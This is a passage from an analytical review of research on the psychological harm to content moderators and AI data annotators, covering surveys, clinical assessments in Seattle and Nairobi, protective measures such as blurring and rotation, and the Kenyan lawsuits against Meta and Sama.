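Moderators exposed to disturbing material daily scored 4.7 points higher for distress, on a scale of 0 to 40, than those exposed less than monthly. Their secondary trauma scores were 8.9 points higher, on a scale of 17 to 85. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, location and time in the job. General wellbeing did not differ significantly between the two groups.

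Spence and DeMarco call this a dose-response effect, which usually means that each increase in exposure brings more harm. Their figures look more like a threshold. On both scales, the scores of moderators with weekly or monthly exposure differed by only about 0.2 points from those of moderators who were hardly ever exposed. Only the daily group stood out. If that holds elsewhere, companies could help reviewers more by giving them days without disturbing material than by removing a few items from each shift. But only 46 people reported daily exposure, and they judged for themselves what counted as distressing. Someone who is already unwell may find more of the same material upsetting.

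The earlier survey also found higher distress among people with daily exposure, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work and feeling bad about taking breaks. Support may protect people from the effects of the material. Distressed people may also feel less supported and guiltier about breaks. If so, these factors are partly symptoms, and adjusting for them hides some of the harm.

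#### Counselling, confidentiality and coping

About two-thirds of the moderators in the 2025 survey had used the company's wellbeing services. They had lower secondary trauma scores than those who had not, but the two groups did not differ significantly in general distress or wellbeing. When asked directly, 61 per cent of participants said the service made them feel valued or heard, and 40 per cent thought it had improved their mental health. People can value a service that does not relieve their symptoms, but it is also possible that those who feel worse are more likely to seek help, which would make an effective service look useless in a survey like this.

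Nearly a third were at least somewhat concerned that the service was not confidential. They had clearly higher distress and secondary trauma scores and lower wellbeing, as in the research group's earlier work. Worrying that a counsellor will talk to your manager could be stressful in itself or stop you from speaking openly in a session. But people with serious symptoms may also worry more about confidentiality because they have more to hide.

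Spence and DeMarco also studied how moderators cope. Moderators who did more problem-focused coping, which means acting on the source of stress, had less distress and better wellbeing. Avoidant coping, such as denial or drinking, was associated with more distress and lower wellbeing. The findings on emotion-focused coping, such as seeking comfort from others, are unclear because the article links it to lower distress and then, a few lines later, to higher distress.

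Spence and DeMarco suggest training moderators in problem-focused coping, which means acting on the source of the stress. But moderators can do this only if their employer allows it, for example by letting them switch to another type of material. Those who reported more problem-focused coping may simply have had more control over their work.

### Clinical interviews in the United States

Questionnaires can overstate how many people have a disorder. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) offers a rare check on this because some moderators in the study completed both a questionnaire and a clinical interview.

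Their larger sample consisted of 166 moderators in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, who spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material. Of these, 25.9 per cent scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD and 48.5 per cent scored above the cut-off for depression. They reported an average of 13 intrusive memories from work in the previous two weeks.

The smaller sample consisted of 19 moderators in the Seattle area and 26 people in data labelling or technical support who did not expect to see distressing material. On the questionnaire, 5 of the 19 moderators (26.3 per cent) scored above the PTSD cut-off, almost the same share as abroad. In the interviews, only one of them met the criteria for current PTSD.

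Part of the gap probably arises because the questionnaire covered trauma from any part of a person's life, while the interviewers asked specifically about trauma from moderation. A moderator who had survived a car crash could score highly on the questionnaire because of the crash. With only 19 people, chance also matters a great deal. Still, a survey's "probable PTSD" figure should not be reported as the number of people with PTSD caused by their work.

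On the questionnaires, moderators did not differ significantly in PTSD or depression from a comparison group of data labellers and support workers, who reviewed ordinary material. More than 30 per cent of the comparison group scored above the depression cut-off, and they reported more alcohol problems than the moderators did. In the interviews, 3 of the 19 moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with none of the 26 others. Gauthier and colleagues describe this as an eightfold risk, but the result would have looked much weaker with one fewer case among the moderators. Three months later, there was no difference between the groups.

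Moderators also scored much higher for PTSD symptoms in the interviews, though their average was still low, at 5.6 out of 80 against 0.04 for the comparison group. The size of the difference is misleading because only one of the 26 people in the comparison group had trauma that the interviewers counted, so the other 25 apparently scored zero automatically.

Hours of exposure did not predict PTSD or depression in either sample. This is consistent with Spence and DeMarco's finding, because most participants spent only two to four hours a day on such material, and too few spent eight for the study to detect an effect at that level. Negative thoughts such as "I'm a loser" were the strongest predictor of symptoms, but these thoughts are a typical part of depression, which makes the result less informative.

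### The Nairobi assessments

The highest reported rate of PTSD among moderators comes from Kenya. Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, examined former Facebook moderators who had worked for Sama between 2019 and 2023 and were suing Meta and Sama. Their lawyers filed his reports with the city's employment court on 4 December 2024. Of the 185 people in the case, 144 volunteered to be assessed, and Kanyanya classed 81 per cent of those 144 as having severe PTSD (Stockwell, 2024, *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*).

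One moderator described waking in cold sweats from nightmares about the material, and having flashbacks and paranoia. Another developed a fear of dotted patterns after seeing a picture of maggots coming out of a decomposing hand. The examinations took place about a year after the moderators had stopped moderating, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*. Kanyanya thought that many were still in a precarious emotional state. Distress that lasts for a year is more serious than the brief distress that a screening questionnaire might pick up.

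Some later articles credit the 81 per cent figure to a TIME investigation into the pay and working conditions of Sama's Facebook moderators. TIME published that investigation in February 2022, almost three years before the lawyers filed the assessments. The figure also does not describe the workers who labelled text for OpenAI, though the two groups are easy to confuse because Sama employed both.

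The assessments have an important advantage over the surveys because a senior psychiatrist made the diagnoses. But 81 per cent is not a reliable estimate for moderators in general. The people he examined had joined a lawsuit over the harm the job had done them, then volunteered for an assessment. Moderators who felt fine had little reason to do either. A diagnosis would also help the people he examined claim compensation. That need not mean anyone lied, but PTSD has no blood test, so an assessor relies heavily on what the person reports. Stockwell does not say whether Kanyanya used a standard interview or whether a second psychiatrist checked any of the diagnoses.

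Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports the case, went further and said the work had traumatised "100 percent" of those tested. Meta declined to comment on the medical reports because of the litigation, but said that its contracts with outsourcing firms set expectations on counselling and pay, and that moderators could blur graphic material.

Selection could have raised this rate considerably. Eighty-one per cent of 144 is about 117 people, and Sama's Nairobi hub had 260 moderators when it made them all redundant in 2023. If nobody outside the assessed group had severe PTSD, the rate would be 45 per cent of those 260, and lower still if moderators who had left earlier were counted. That would still be far above the 4 per cent that Gauthier and colleagues cite for people who develop PTSD after a potentially traumatic event, although most of those people were not exposed day after day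 for years. If most of Kanyanya's diagnoses are right, work at the hub seriously injured a large number of people, whatever the exact percentage.

### Whether the work causes the symptoms

The distress among moderators in all of these studies could have causes other than the material they reviewed. The job might attract people who were already struggling or had few other options, and outsourcing firms often pay badly and dismiss workers at short notice. The Nairobi moderators had lost their jobs about a year before Kanyanya examined them, which could by itself explain some of the depression he diagnosed but does not easily explain flashbacks to particular videos.

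Earlier trauma is a more serious problem for the causal claim. Someone who has experienced violence is more likely to develop symptoms after reviewing violent material, and may also have had symptoms beforehand. *Secondary distress in violence researchers*, a randomised trial among people who study violence, asked participants at the start about violence in their own lives. Neither of the Spence surveys adjusted for past trauma. Gauthier and colleagues found that 58 per cent of their Seattle moderators had suffered major depression at some point, compared with 27 per cent of the others, but a lifetime figure includes episodes from before the job.

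A worker's past trauma would not clear an employer of responsibility. If violent videos bring back symptoms in a worker who had recovered from an assault, the job has still harmed that worker.

Following people over time can help to separate cause from effect. In one large study, *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) tracked 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing firm that employs all of the researchers. TaskUs screened applicants psychologically and offered them resilience training. Average scores for secondary traumatic stress stayed low and almost flat, at 21.1 in the first three months, 21.5 after five to ten months and 21.2 after 11 to 16 months.

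This is evidence against the idea that moderation injures nearly everyone who does it. However, only 131 people took part in the last stage, and they had started in slightly better condition than those who dropped out, with an average score of 20.2 compared with about 21.8. Their average rose by one point, which could be chance. Some of the others had joined too late for a third survey, but any who quit because of the material would also be missing. People had been in the job for two months on average when they took the first survey, so it would have missed any harm done in the first few weeks. The study also had no comparison group.

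If the worst-affected workers left their jobs, surveys of current staff would understate the harm. Open surveys and lawsuits are biased toward overstating it, because workers who were harmed are more likely to take part, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Individual cases can show links between material and symptoms that are lost in averages. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 35-year-old woman in Barcelona with no psychiatric history who developed PTSD after five years as a moderator, during which she saw sexual assaults and child abuse. She had daily panic attacks and intrusive images of the material, and she feared so intensely for her son's safety that she avoided being around him. Treatment helped only partly. Her symptoms matched what she had watched, which makes another cause much less likely. *The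 Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators* (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2023), a qualitative study, also found anger, anxiety and intrusive thoughts about the material among moderators who had seen child sexual abuse.

A proper experiment would randomly assign people to view disturbing or harmless material for years, which no ethics committee would allow. Researchers can run a mild version. In *No Evidence of Protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026), 202 online participants judged 32 images, most of them graphic, against rules like Facebook's. They then read an unrelated article for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came back to mind. This measures intrusive memories well, but having such memories a few minutes after seeing 32 images is very different from having a disorder that lasts for a year. There was also no group that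 saw only harmless images, because the experiment was testing a coping technique.

There is strong evidence that the work has caused psychological injury in some individuals, and the higher scores among people exposed daily suggest that it harms many others. DSM-5 recognises exposure at work as a possible cause of PTSD. Nobody can yet give a trustworthy figure for how many moderators the work injures. The Seattle interviews produced a rate of 5 per cent and the Nairobi assessments a rate of 81 per cent, but the two groups differed in almost every way, including pay. More than half of the Seattle moderators earned at least $90,000 a year.

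### Text compared with images and video

The findings on moderators apply most directly to annotators who do nearly the same work, such as the Nairobi workers who sort massacre videos to train models. An annotator who zooms in on a dead person's wounds to outline them may be at greater risk, because outlining takes much longer than the 10 to 30 seconds moderators typically have for a decision.

The findings are harder to apply to people who only read, because the surveys do not report results for text separately, although many participants reviewed it along with images and video. Text might be less harmful because it leaves out the sights and sounds, but readers often picture what it describes. The Sama worker with recurring visions told Perrigo that by Friday he was "disturbed from thinking through that picture", which he had formed himself. In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample,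 moderators who tended to think in vivid mental images had somewhat worse PTSD symptoms, but the Seattle sample did not show this.

Pendse and colleagues describe an experiment that compared text with sight and sound more directly. Participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she got a memory question wrong. They knew she was not real but still showed physical signs of stress. Those who communicated with her only through text reacted less strongly than those who saw and heard her, though still noticeably. This suggests that text is milder but not harmless. The experiment was short and put participants in the role of the person causing pain, so it is more relevant to adversarial testers than to people who label text.

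Text annotators may also fall outside the definition of PTSD. The manual refers to details of actual traumatic events, and some of what AI workers read is fiction or was generated by a model. One passage in the OpenAI project was an erotic story in which a villain rapes Batman's sidekick, Robin. A strict psychiatrist might decide that such a story could not cause PTSD, however bad the reader's nightmares. But workers often can't tell whether a description of abuse is real, and the project mixed many kinds of text. Studies of text annotators should therefore measure symptoms such as intrusive memories and poor sleep as well as diagnoses, or they could miss people who are unwell.

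Chat raters may be affected less by the material itself than by knowing that a real person wrote it. A rater who reads a message from someone considering suicide may still have time to help, whereas a moderator who sees a video of a suicide is usually too late. But the safeguards that protect the user's privacy can prevent the rater from finding out who the person is. This situation resembles those that cause moral injury more than those that cause PTSD, so a survey that measured only PTSD would probably miss the injury.

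## Measures meant to protect reviewers' health

Employers can reduce how much disturbing material reviewers see, make it less vivid, or help reviewers cope with it. Reducing exposure has the simplest rationale, but researchers have tested it the least. They have more often tested making the material less vivid, partly because volunteers can judge blurred pictures online in half an hour. The most careful of these tests found no benefit.

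### Exposure limits and rotation

In *The People Behind the Screens*, the international trade union federation UNI Global Union calls on technology companies to adopt eight protections, the first of which is strict time limits on exposure to harmful material. Perrigo (2025), in *Global Safety Rules Aim to Protect AI's Most Traumatized Workers*, connects the campaign to outsourced workers who review graphic content to train AI. In the federation's survey of 206 moderators, 81 per cent said their employer needed to do more for their mental health. The vendor TELUS says it believes it already complies with all eight protections.

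The evidence for time limits is indirect and comes mainly from Spence and DeMarco, who found that moderators who saw distressing material every day were worse off than those who saw it weekly or less. Gauthier and colleagues found no link between daily hours and symptoms, but few of their participants spent long days on such material, probably because employers already limit those hours. The researchers still recommend daily and weekly limits, along with periods of other work lasting weeks or months.

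A limit on hours does not automatically limit how much people see. University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) reports that moderators in India assess around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or one every 19 seconds. If their employer halved the hours but kept the same daily target, moderators would see just as much and have less than ten seconds for each decision. A limit on the number of items would prevent that, but it would do little for an annotator who spends an hour outlining the wounds in one photograph. Employers probably need to set both limits and lower their targets.

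Rotation spreads exposure over more people. Suppose a team of 20 has 20 person-days of disturbing work each week. Four people could each do five days, or all 20 could each do one. If harm starts only with daily exposure, as Spence and DeMarco's figures suggest, the second schedule is much safer. If every hour does the same harm, the total harm is the same under both schedules. If a single terrible video can injure someone, rotation makes it more likely that a vulnerable person will see one.

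Nobody appears to have tested rotation's effect on reviewers' health by randomly assigning them to different schedules. A large vendor could do so fairly easily by introducing rotation in some teams a few months before the others.

### A right to decline

OpenAI and Scale AI both say workers could refuse or stop disturbing tasks. The option to refuse protects workers only if they know beforehand what a task contains and can afford to turn it down. The Sama workers who labelled text for OpenAI could lose a bonus, and crowdworkers paid by the task lose income with each one they skip.

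Researchers have started to work on one of these measures, content warnings. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) is about how to disclose risks to crowdworkers who handle harmful content for AI safety. It refers to the guidance that Prolific, a platform for online studies, gives participants on interpreting content warnings. But a label such as "violence" covers both a pub fight and a beheading. People who rate chats are harder to warn, because nobody knows what a user has confided until a person or a program has read it.

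A serious right to decline a task would include a specific warning, another task at the same pay, and a promise that refusals don't affect a worker's rating. No study seems to have measured whether such a right improves reviewers' health. One plausible advantage over a uniform limit is that people often know what they can't bear. A new parent, for example, might be able to review hate speech but not depictions of child abuse.

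### Whether AI can take over the exposure

Software already keeps some material away from reviewers. The simplest method compares a digital fingerprint of each incoming image with fingerprints of images that people have already judged. This spares reviewers from seeing the same image again, but it can't identify new ones. For new material, companies use a classifier, a model that estimates how likely an item is to break a rule. The company can then delete items with very high scores, allow those with very low scores, and send the rest to reviewers.

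A classifier usually has to learn from examples that people have labelled. Some people must therefore be exposed to harmful material before the software can protect anyone, as Das, Dang and Lease (2020) point out in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*. Sama's workers read passages for OpenAI so that a filter could later screen far more text than they could. The filter may well reduce total exposure, but it does little for the workers who read the passages. New slang, rules and kinds of abuse also require new labels.

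Feedback from AI models goes further, because it replaces the reviewer in the second step of RLHF. The developer writes principles that describe what makes a reply good or bad. If a user asks for help with poisoning somebody, for example, a model compares two possible replies against these principles and records which is better. The reward model then learns from these choices as it would from human preference labels, and nobody has to read either reply. If the prompt came from a real user, this also protects that user's privacy.

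People still have to write the principles and check whether the model applies them properly. To check whether it judges descriptions of torture correctly, they have to read some of those descriptions. Skipping the check would protect reviewers completely, but the chatbot would then be trained on any mistake the model made consistently.

Human reviewers tend to get the cases where context matters. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *HateBuffer*, note that automatic systems sometimes flag people who repeat hateful language to oppose it. They cite X's transparency report for 2024, in which automated systems alone dealt with only 0.25 per cent of the more than two million hate speech posts that X removed. That figure covers one company in 2024 and is a poor guide to what AI can do now, since newer models are much better at interpreting context.

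Better models can't remove every difficulty, because people disagree about some cases. Park and colleagues describe a test of a toxicity classifier that had scored 0.95, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When researchers accounted for how inconsistent the human annotators were, its score fell to 0.73. If people can't agree whether a joke is hateful, a model can at best predict what some of them would say, and somebody has to decide whose view counts.

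Automation can also make the remaining jobs worse. In an invented example, 100 reviewers each see 500 items a day, 50 of them disturbing. A filter then takes over 80 per cent of the harmless items and 40 per cent of the disturbing ones. The disturbing items that people see fall from 5,000 a day to 3,000, but they rise from a tenth of the queue to a quarter. If the company keeps the quota at 500 items, it needs only 24 reviewers, and each of them sees 125 disturbing items a day. Under a fixed quota, each remaining reviewer would see more disturbing items whenever the filter takes over a larger share of the harmless material than of the disturbing material. The company could prevent this by lowering the quota as the filter improves.

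### Blurred and greyscale images

Facebook lets its moderators blur images or view them in greyscale. This should help, because colour makes pictures more arousing and easier to remember, and blur hides wounds and faces. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) tested both methods in two preregistered studies, reported in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*.

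In the first study, 309 people in the United States acted as moderators. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the same 32 images unmodified, in greyscale or blurred. Twenty-four of the images showed unpleasant things such as dead bodies, torture and cruelty to animals. Participants decided whether each image broke rules modelled on Facebook's and, if so, which rule. They rated their mood and anxiety before and after the task, then took the same kind of five-minute reading test for intrusive memories that McDonough and colleagues used.

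The task made people feel worse by about the same amount in all three groups. Greyscale and blur made no significant difference to positive mood, negative mood or anxiety. The researchers calculated that the data were 17 to 25 times more likely if the images' format had no effect on these measures than if it had one. The number of intrusive memories did not differ significantly either. The blur group had about 42 per cent more of them than the group that saw unmodified images, but this could easily be chance.

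Real moderators can choose whether to modify images, so the second study gave 365 people that choice. Most (255) wanted unmodified images, and half of those said they wanted to judge accurately. Another 59 chose greyscale and 51 chose blur. Again there was no difference in mood or anxiety. People who chose greyscale or blur had an average of 8.8 intrusive memories in five minutes, compared with 9.2 for the others, but found the memories more distressing.

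People who are easily upset by gore probably chose greyscale or blur more often, so that last result does not show that blur makes memories more distressing. Without these filters, they might have fared much worse than everyone else, in which case the filters helped them even though the scores were similar. The first study does not have this problem, because participants did not choose their format, and it found no benefit either.

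Nevertheless, about two-thirds of the participants who chose greyscale, and half of those who chose blur, said it made the images or the task less impactful. A company that only asked its moderators whether they liked the tool could easily conclude that the tool was protecting them.

#### How hiding detail could backfire

Lewitzka and colleagues suggest that viewers fill in what they cannot see. Someone shown a blurred figure on the ground may imagine a corpse when the person is asleep. In greyscale, a spilled drink could look like blood. Imagined details can feel real enough to cause distress. Working them out may also link the image to more of the viewer's memories, so that more things later remind them of it.

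Participants' answers fit this explanation only partly. On a scale from 1 to 4, the blur group in the first study rated their effort to imagine missing details at 3.8, and the greyscale group rated their effort to imagine colours at 2.8. The ratings are not directly comparable because the questions were different. In the second study, people who had seen unmodified images had the clearest mental images afterwards. Imagination might replace some of what blur removes, but neither study shows that this is why blur failed to help.

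#### Why earlier tests looked better

Google had reported more encouraging results from a test with its own moderators during live review work, described in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019). Moderators worked with ordinary images for two weeks, then with greyscale images (76 people) or blurred ones (37 people) for another two. They could switch greyscale images back to colour, or hover over a blurred image to see the original. Positive mood rose with greyscale and fell with blur, which moderators found frustrating. Negative mood did not change significantly in either group, though the test may have been too small to detect a modest change.

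A major strength of the study is that it tested greyscale with real moderators at work. But everyone saw the ordinary images first and knew when the format changed, so some may have felt better because they expected to. The study also had no group that kept the ordinary images for all four weeks, so an easier batch of work in the last two weeks could be mistaken for a benefit of greyscale.

Das and colleagues tested whether letting people control the blur helps. They recruited crowdworkers, gave each nine images, and compared six designs. Three of the designs let people remove blur, one with a slider, one by clicking on small areas, and one by hovering over them.

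| Design | Accuracy compared with no blur | Share who would feel "emotionally drained" by this work |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Fixed medium blur | 11.5 points lower | 30% |
| Fixed strong blur | 27 points lower | 19% |
| Slider | No significant difference | 36% |
| Click | No significant difference | 51% |
| Hover | No significant difference | 18% |

People who used the slider were in a significantly more positive mood than those who saw unblurred images, and the hover design significantly reduced overall exhaustion scores. Negative mood hardly differed between the designs. Das and colleagues recommend the hover design because people using it judged images as accurately and quickly as those who saw them unblurred.

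These results are promising for accuracy but weak evidence about health. Only three of each person's nine images were violent, and some were cartoons. People answered the exhaustion questions by imagining how a job they did not have would make them feel. Lewitzka and colleagues used a fixed blur and let people choose a format only once for the whole set. Their findings therefore don't rule out a benefit from adjusting each image, and being able to decide what to look at may matter more than the blur.

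Lewitzka and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between formats. Every group averaged more than 13 correct answers on 14 clear violations. But the researchers had already excluded people who got more than three of these wrong, which would hide some of any accuracy lost to blurring. Most participants were not moderators, and none worked under time pressure or saw video.

In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), blurring only part of an image reduced participants' negative feelings by about a quarter on average, and 96 per cent of them could still tell what the image showed. *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* found that turning videos into cartoons could reduce moderators' negative emotions. Such filters might be good enough for deciding whether to delete something, but an annotator teaching a model to describe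 injuries needs the colour and detail the filters remove.

Employers risk little by offering an adjustable blur that workers can switch off, but they should not count it as protection when deciding how many hours of graphic material a person can safely review.

### Softened text

Text affects readers mostly through its meaning. Park and colleagues built a tool called HateBuffer that hides the name of the targeted group and uses a language model to replace offensive expressions with milder ones. Moderators can click to see the original. Eighty people in South Korea judged 100 online comments, half of them hateful. Twenty saw the comments as written, and the other 60 saw them with one or more of these changes.

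People who saw altered comments rated them as less hateful, but they ended the task in just as bad a mood and just as tired. Of those who saw milder wording and could not reveal the original, 75 per cent said it had protected their wellbeing. As with greyscale images, people's opinions of the tool did not match their answers on the mood questionnaire. But with only 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

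The alterations did not significantly change accuracy, but people took about 26 minutes to judge the paraphrased comments, compared with 18 for the originals. That would be too slow for a moderator with a quota. Softening is also unsuitable for some AI training work. If OpenAI wants a filter to recognise graphic abuse, an annotator who reads a milder version may mislabel the original.

### Breaks and resilience training

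Some measures leave the material unchanged and try to help reviewers recover from it. Results for pleasant images during breaks are mixed. *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* reports that showing moderators positive videos between the ones they reviewed reduced their negative emotions. *Awe versus Aww* tested pictures of baby animals and landscapes on more than 300 experienced moderators who were judging text posts, and found that accumulated negative emotion probably cancelled most of the effect. The longer people had been moderators, the worse they felt.

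Savio and colleagues studied 311 TaskUs moderators in a resilience training programme called the TaskUs Method 2.0. In regular sessions, coaches and mental health professionals used role play, games and discussion to teach skills such as calming the nervous system. TaskUs paid moderators to attend during their shifts, and 80 to 90 per cent did so, which is a high rate for a job with production targets.

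Secondary traumatic stress stayed almost flat, as the previous section described, but some other scores got worse. Among the 131 people who took part in the last stage, burnout rose by 1.2 points and satisfaction from helping others fell by 1.6, both on scales from 10 to 50. Resilience, which the programme was meant to build, fell by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 40. These changes were small but statistically significant. TaskUs ran its surveys over 18 months, which is sometimes given as the length of the study, but people who completed all three stages did so over about 11 months.

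Savio and colleagues think the programme probably explains the stable trauma scores, but nobody can tell without a comparison group. The scores would look the same if the programme did nothing and the work did little measurable harm to these people in their first year. The researchers point instead to earlier studies in which moderators were more distressed, but those studies covered different people and often used different questionnaires.

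TaskUs also chose its moderators partly for their ability to cope. *The cognitive adaptability and resiliency employment screener (CARES)* describes a 67-item hiring test for this work that its developers tried out in the Philippines. Such a test may keep vulnerable people out of a dangerous job, but it does not make the job safer. Screening also makes it harder to know whether training would help moderators at a company that hires anyone who applies.

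Another reason for caution is that TaskUs sells moderation services and ran both the programme and the study. The researchers were not involved in delivering the programme or managing the moderators, and they published the unfavourable results, but a study by outsiders would be more convincing.

Savio and colleagues argue that it would be wrong to withhold support from some moderators just to create a comparison group. This assumes that the programme works, which a trial would test. A trial also doesn't have to leave anyone without help. *Evaluating the effectiveness of a group-based resilience intervention versus psychoeducation* randomly assigned emergency responders in England to either a six-week resilience course or education about mental health. Savio and colleagues themselves suggest comparing programmes in future.

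### Confidential counselling

Some moderators have little access to counselling. Das and colleagues cite a 2019 newspaper report that five counsellors supported about 450 moderators in Austin, Texas. If each counsellor held 25 individual sessions a week, a moderator would get one every three or four weeks. Contract workers often have less access than employees. Pendse and colleagues describe a moderator who lacked adequate health insurance and had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see her psychiatrist.

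Many moderators who have access to counselling avoid it. Some told researchers that they were afraid of traumatising the counsellor, and others wanted to leave work at work. Spence and DeMarco found that nearly a third had some doubts about confidentiality, which may be another reason. An outside counsellor who reports nothing to the employer, not even who attended, would address these doubts. No trial seems to have tested whether this arrangement leads more people to seek help or improves their recovery.

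Talking to colleagues may be as useful as talking to a professional. In an earlier survey that Pendse and colleagues cite, moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but using mental health services was not significantly associated with lower distress. In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, moderators who had told more people about their job had fewer symptoms of PTSD and depression. This may be because distressed people withdraw from others, and the smaller Seattle sample did not show the same pattern. But if talking does help, an NDA that leaves workers afraid to discuss their job at home could worsen their distress, and crowdworkers who review alone have no colleagues nearby to talk to.

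Gauthier and colleagues also suggest that software could detect signs of strain, such as slower reactions, or ask moderators how distressed they are, and tell them when to take a break. They want the feedback to go to the worker and not to the employer. A manager could use the same data to find slow workers, so moderators would have good reason to hide their distress unless they trusted that the employer wouldn't see the data.

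## Who is legally responsible for reviewers' health and working conditions

A reviewer who wants a court to order exposure limits, counselling or lower quotas, or to award compensation for an illness, first has to establish which company is legally responsible. It could be the vendor that hired the reviewer, the AI company that uses the work, or both. Few cases have got far enough for a court to decide. In Spain, a judge has ruled that a content moderator's job made them ill. In the United States, Facebook paid to settle a large claim without admitting wrongdoing. The Kenyan cases, which raise the question most directly, have not reached trial.

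### Duty of care and employment status

In most countries employers owe their employees a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to protect them from foreseeable harm. A worker who sues for negligence usually has to prove that the company broke this duty and that the breach caused an injury. A reviewer diagnosed with PTSD, for example, must also show that the illness came from the videos they watched for work and that shorter exposure or better support would probably have prevented it.

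A worker's rights depend partly on whether they are an employee or an independent contractor. An employee works for wages under an employer's direction and usually has a right to a minimum wage and some insurance against injury at work. An independent contractor runs their own business, agrees to deliver a result, and has few of those rights. Courts generally consider how a person actually works as well as what the contract calls them. A company misclassifies a worker if it treats them as a contractor when the law would count them as an employee. Two companies are joint employers if each controls enough of a worker's job that the law holds both responsible.

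Freelancers on crowdwork platforms often argue that they are the platform's employees. Staff in a vendor's office already have an employer, but argue that the AI company is responsible too.

### Whether the client shares responsibility

AI companies benefit from reviewers' work, decide what reviewers must look at and how to judge it, and often own the software reviewers use. Workers' lawyers argue that this makes the companies responsible for how the work affects reviewers.

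An AI company's control over reviewers' tools is a better reason to hold it responsible for their health and working conditions than the fact that it benefits from their work or sets the task. The software can determine what reviewers see, how long they have to look at it and whether they can turn the sound off. Benefit alone proves little, since a restaurant benefits from the work of tomato pickers without being their employer. Setting the task is not conclusive either, because anyone who orders a bridge also specifies what to build.

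AI companies reply that the vendor is the employer. The vendor advertised the job, signed the contract, pays the wages and can dismiss reviewers. Its managers may be in the same room as the reviewers, so they can notice when somebody is unwell. A client that pays a specialist firm can reasonably say it did not expect to manage the firm's staff as well.

Suppose a vendor in Nairobi employs a woman to label violent videos for an AI company. The vendor pays her, sets her shifts and hires a counsellor. She works in the AI company's software, which picks the next video, starts a timer and reports her speed to both companies.

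If a reviewer's manager won't let her see the counsellor, the vendor that employs her is at fault. If the review software has no button to mute a video of someone screaming, only the AI company can add one. Responsibility for other problems is harder to assign. The vendor may have set her quota too high, but perhaps because the client pays too little for each video. The vendor can move her to milder work only if some client sends it.

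The law could reasonably hold each company responsible for the risks it could have reduced, but clients might respond by taking less control over working conditions. An AI company that inspects its vendor's counselling has more say over those conditions, and so perhaps more liability, than one that never asks about it. Legislators could avoid this problem by giving clients a minimum duty that applies however little they are involved, such as checking that vendors keep to exposure limits.

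South Korea already uses control as the test for which companies workers can bargain with. Since March 2026, its trade union law has counted a company as an employer if it has "substantial and specific control over working conditions", even if another firm hired the workers, according to Legal 500. Subcontracted workers can then bargain with that company over what it controls, such as workplace safety, according to The Korea Times' *Ruling party railroads pro-labor 'yellow envelope bill'* (2025). Under such a law, the woman in the example could try to negotiate with the AI company over the mute button. But the right to bargain would not entitle her to compensation if she became ill.

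### Motaung's claim against Meta and Sama

Daniel Motaung, a South African, took a job with Sama in Nairobi in 2019 and found that it involved moderating Facebook posts. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit*, his legal filings allege that Sama's advertisements used titles such as "call centre agents" and did not warn applicants about disturbing material. Doctors later diagnosed him with PTSD and severe depression. Sama dismissed him soon after he tried to form a trade union. The company says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues.

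On 10 May 2022 Motaung sued Sama and Meta in Nairobi's Employment and Labour Relations Court. He alleged forced labour and human trafficking, based on the misleading advertisements. He also alleged irregular pay, union-busting and inadequate mental health support. He asked for compensation for current and former Sama staff and an independent human rights audit of the office. He also wanted the court to recognise outsourced moderators as Meta employees with the same pay scale and healthcare, according to JURIST's *Meta sued in Kenya over poor working conditions*. Sama denies the allegations.

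Meta's lawyers argued that the company "was not and has never been" Motaung's employer, and that a Kenyan court could not try a company not registered in Kenya. On the first point, Motaung's lawyers said they would argue that Sama was Meta's agent. Sama's staff worked closely with Facebook's employees and in Facebook's internal systems, and Meta's software tracked the staff's screen time and movement during working hours.

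The court has ruled only on whether it can hear the case. In February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from the case, partly because Meta offers its products in Kenya and earns advertising revenue there, according to Nothias, a researcher at New York University who has written a history of the Kenyan lawsuits. In January 2024 the judge allowed Motaung to serve the legal papers on Meta in the United States and Ireland. Deciding that Meta could be brought into the case and how to notify it had taken 20 months.

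### The claim by about 185 moderators

In January 2023 Meta decided to close the moderation hub that Sama ran. Forty-three moderators sued in March, and the group grew to about 185. They allege that their dismissal was unfair and that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire people who had moderated for Sama.

In early orders, the court told Sama to stop the redundancies and keep paying the moderators, and on 2 June 2023 Justice Byram Ongaya ordered medical, psychiatric and psychological care for them. Nothias writes that the court also held Meta to be the moderators' "true employer", partly because they reviewed posts in Facebook's own software. This is the most support the argument from control over the tools has received in these cases. But the June orders were interim, meant to protect the moderators until trial, and the trial judge can reach a different conclusion.

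In August 2023 the parties agreed to 21 days of confidential mediation, with Kenya's former chief justice Willy Mutunga as mediator. The mediation failed, and Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lead lawyer, accused the companies of asking for extensions to buy time. The moderators then asked the court to hold Meta in contempt, but the court refused in December.

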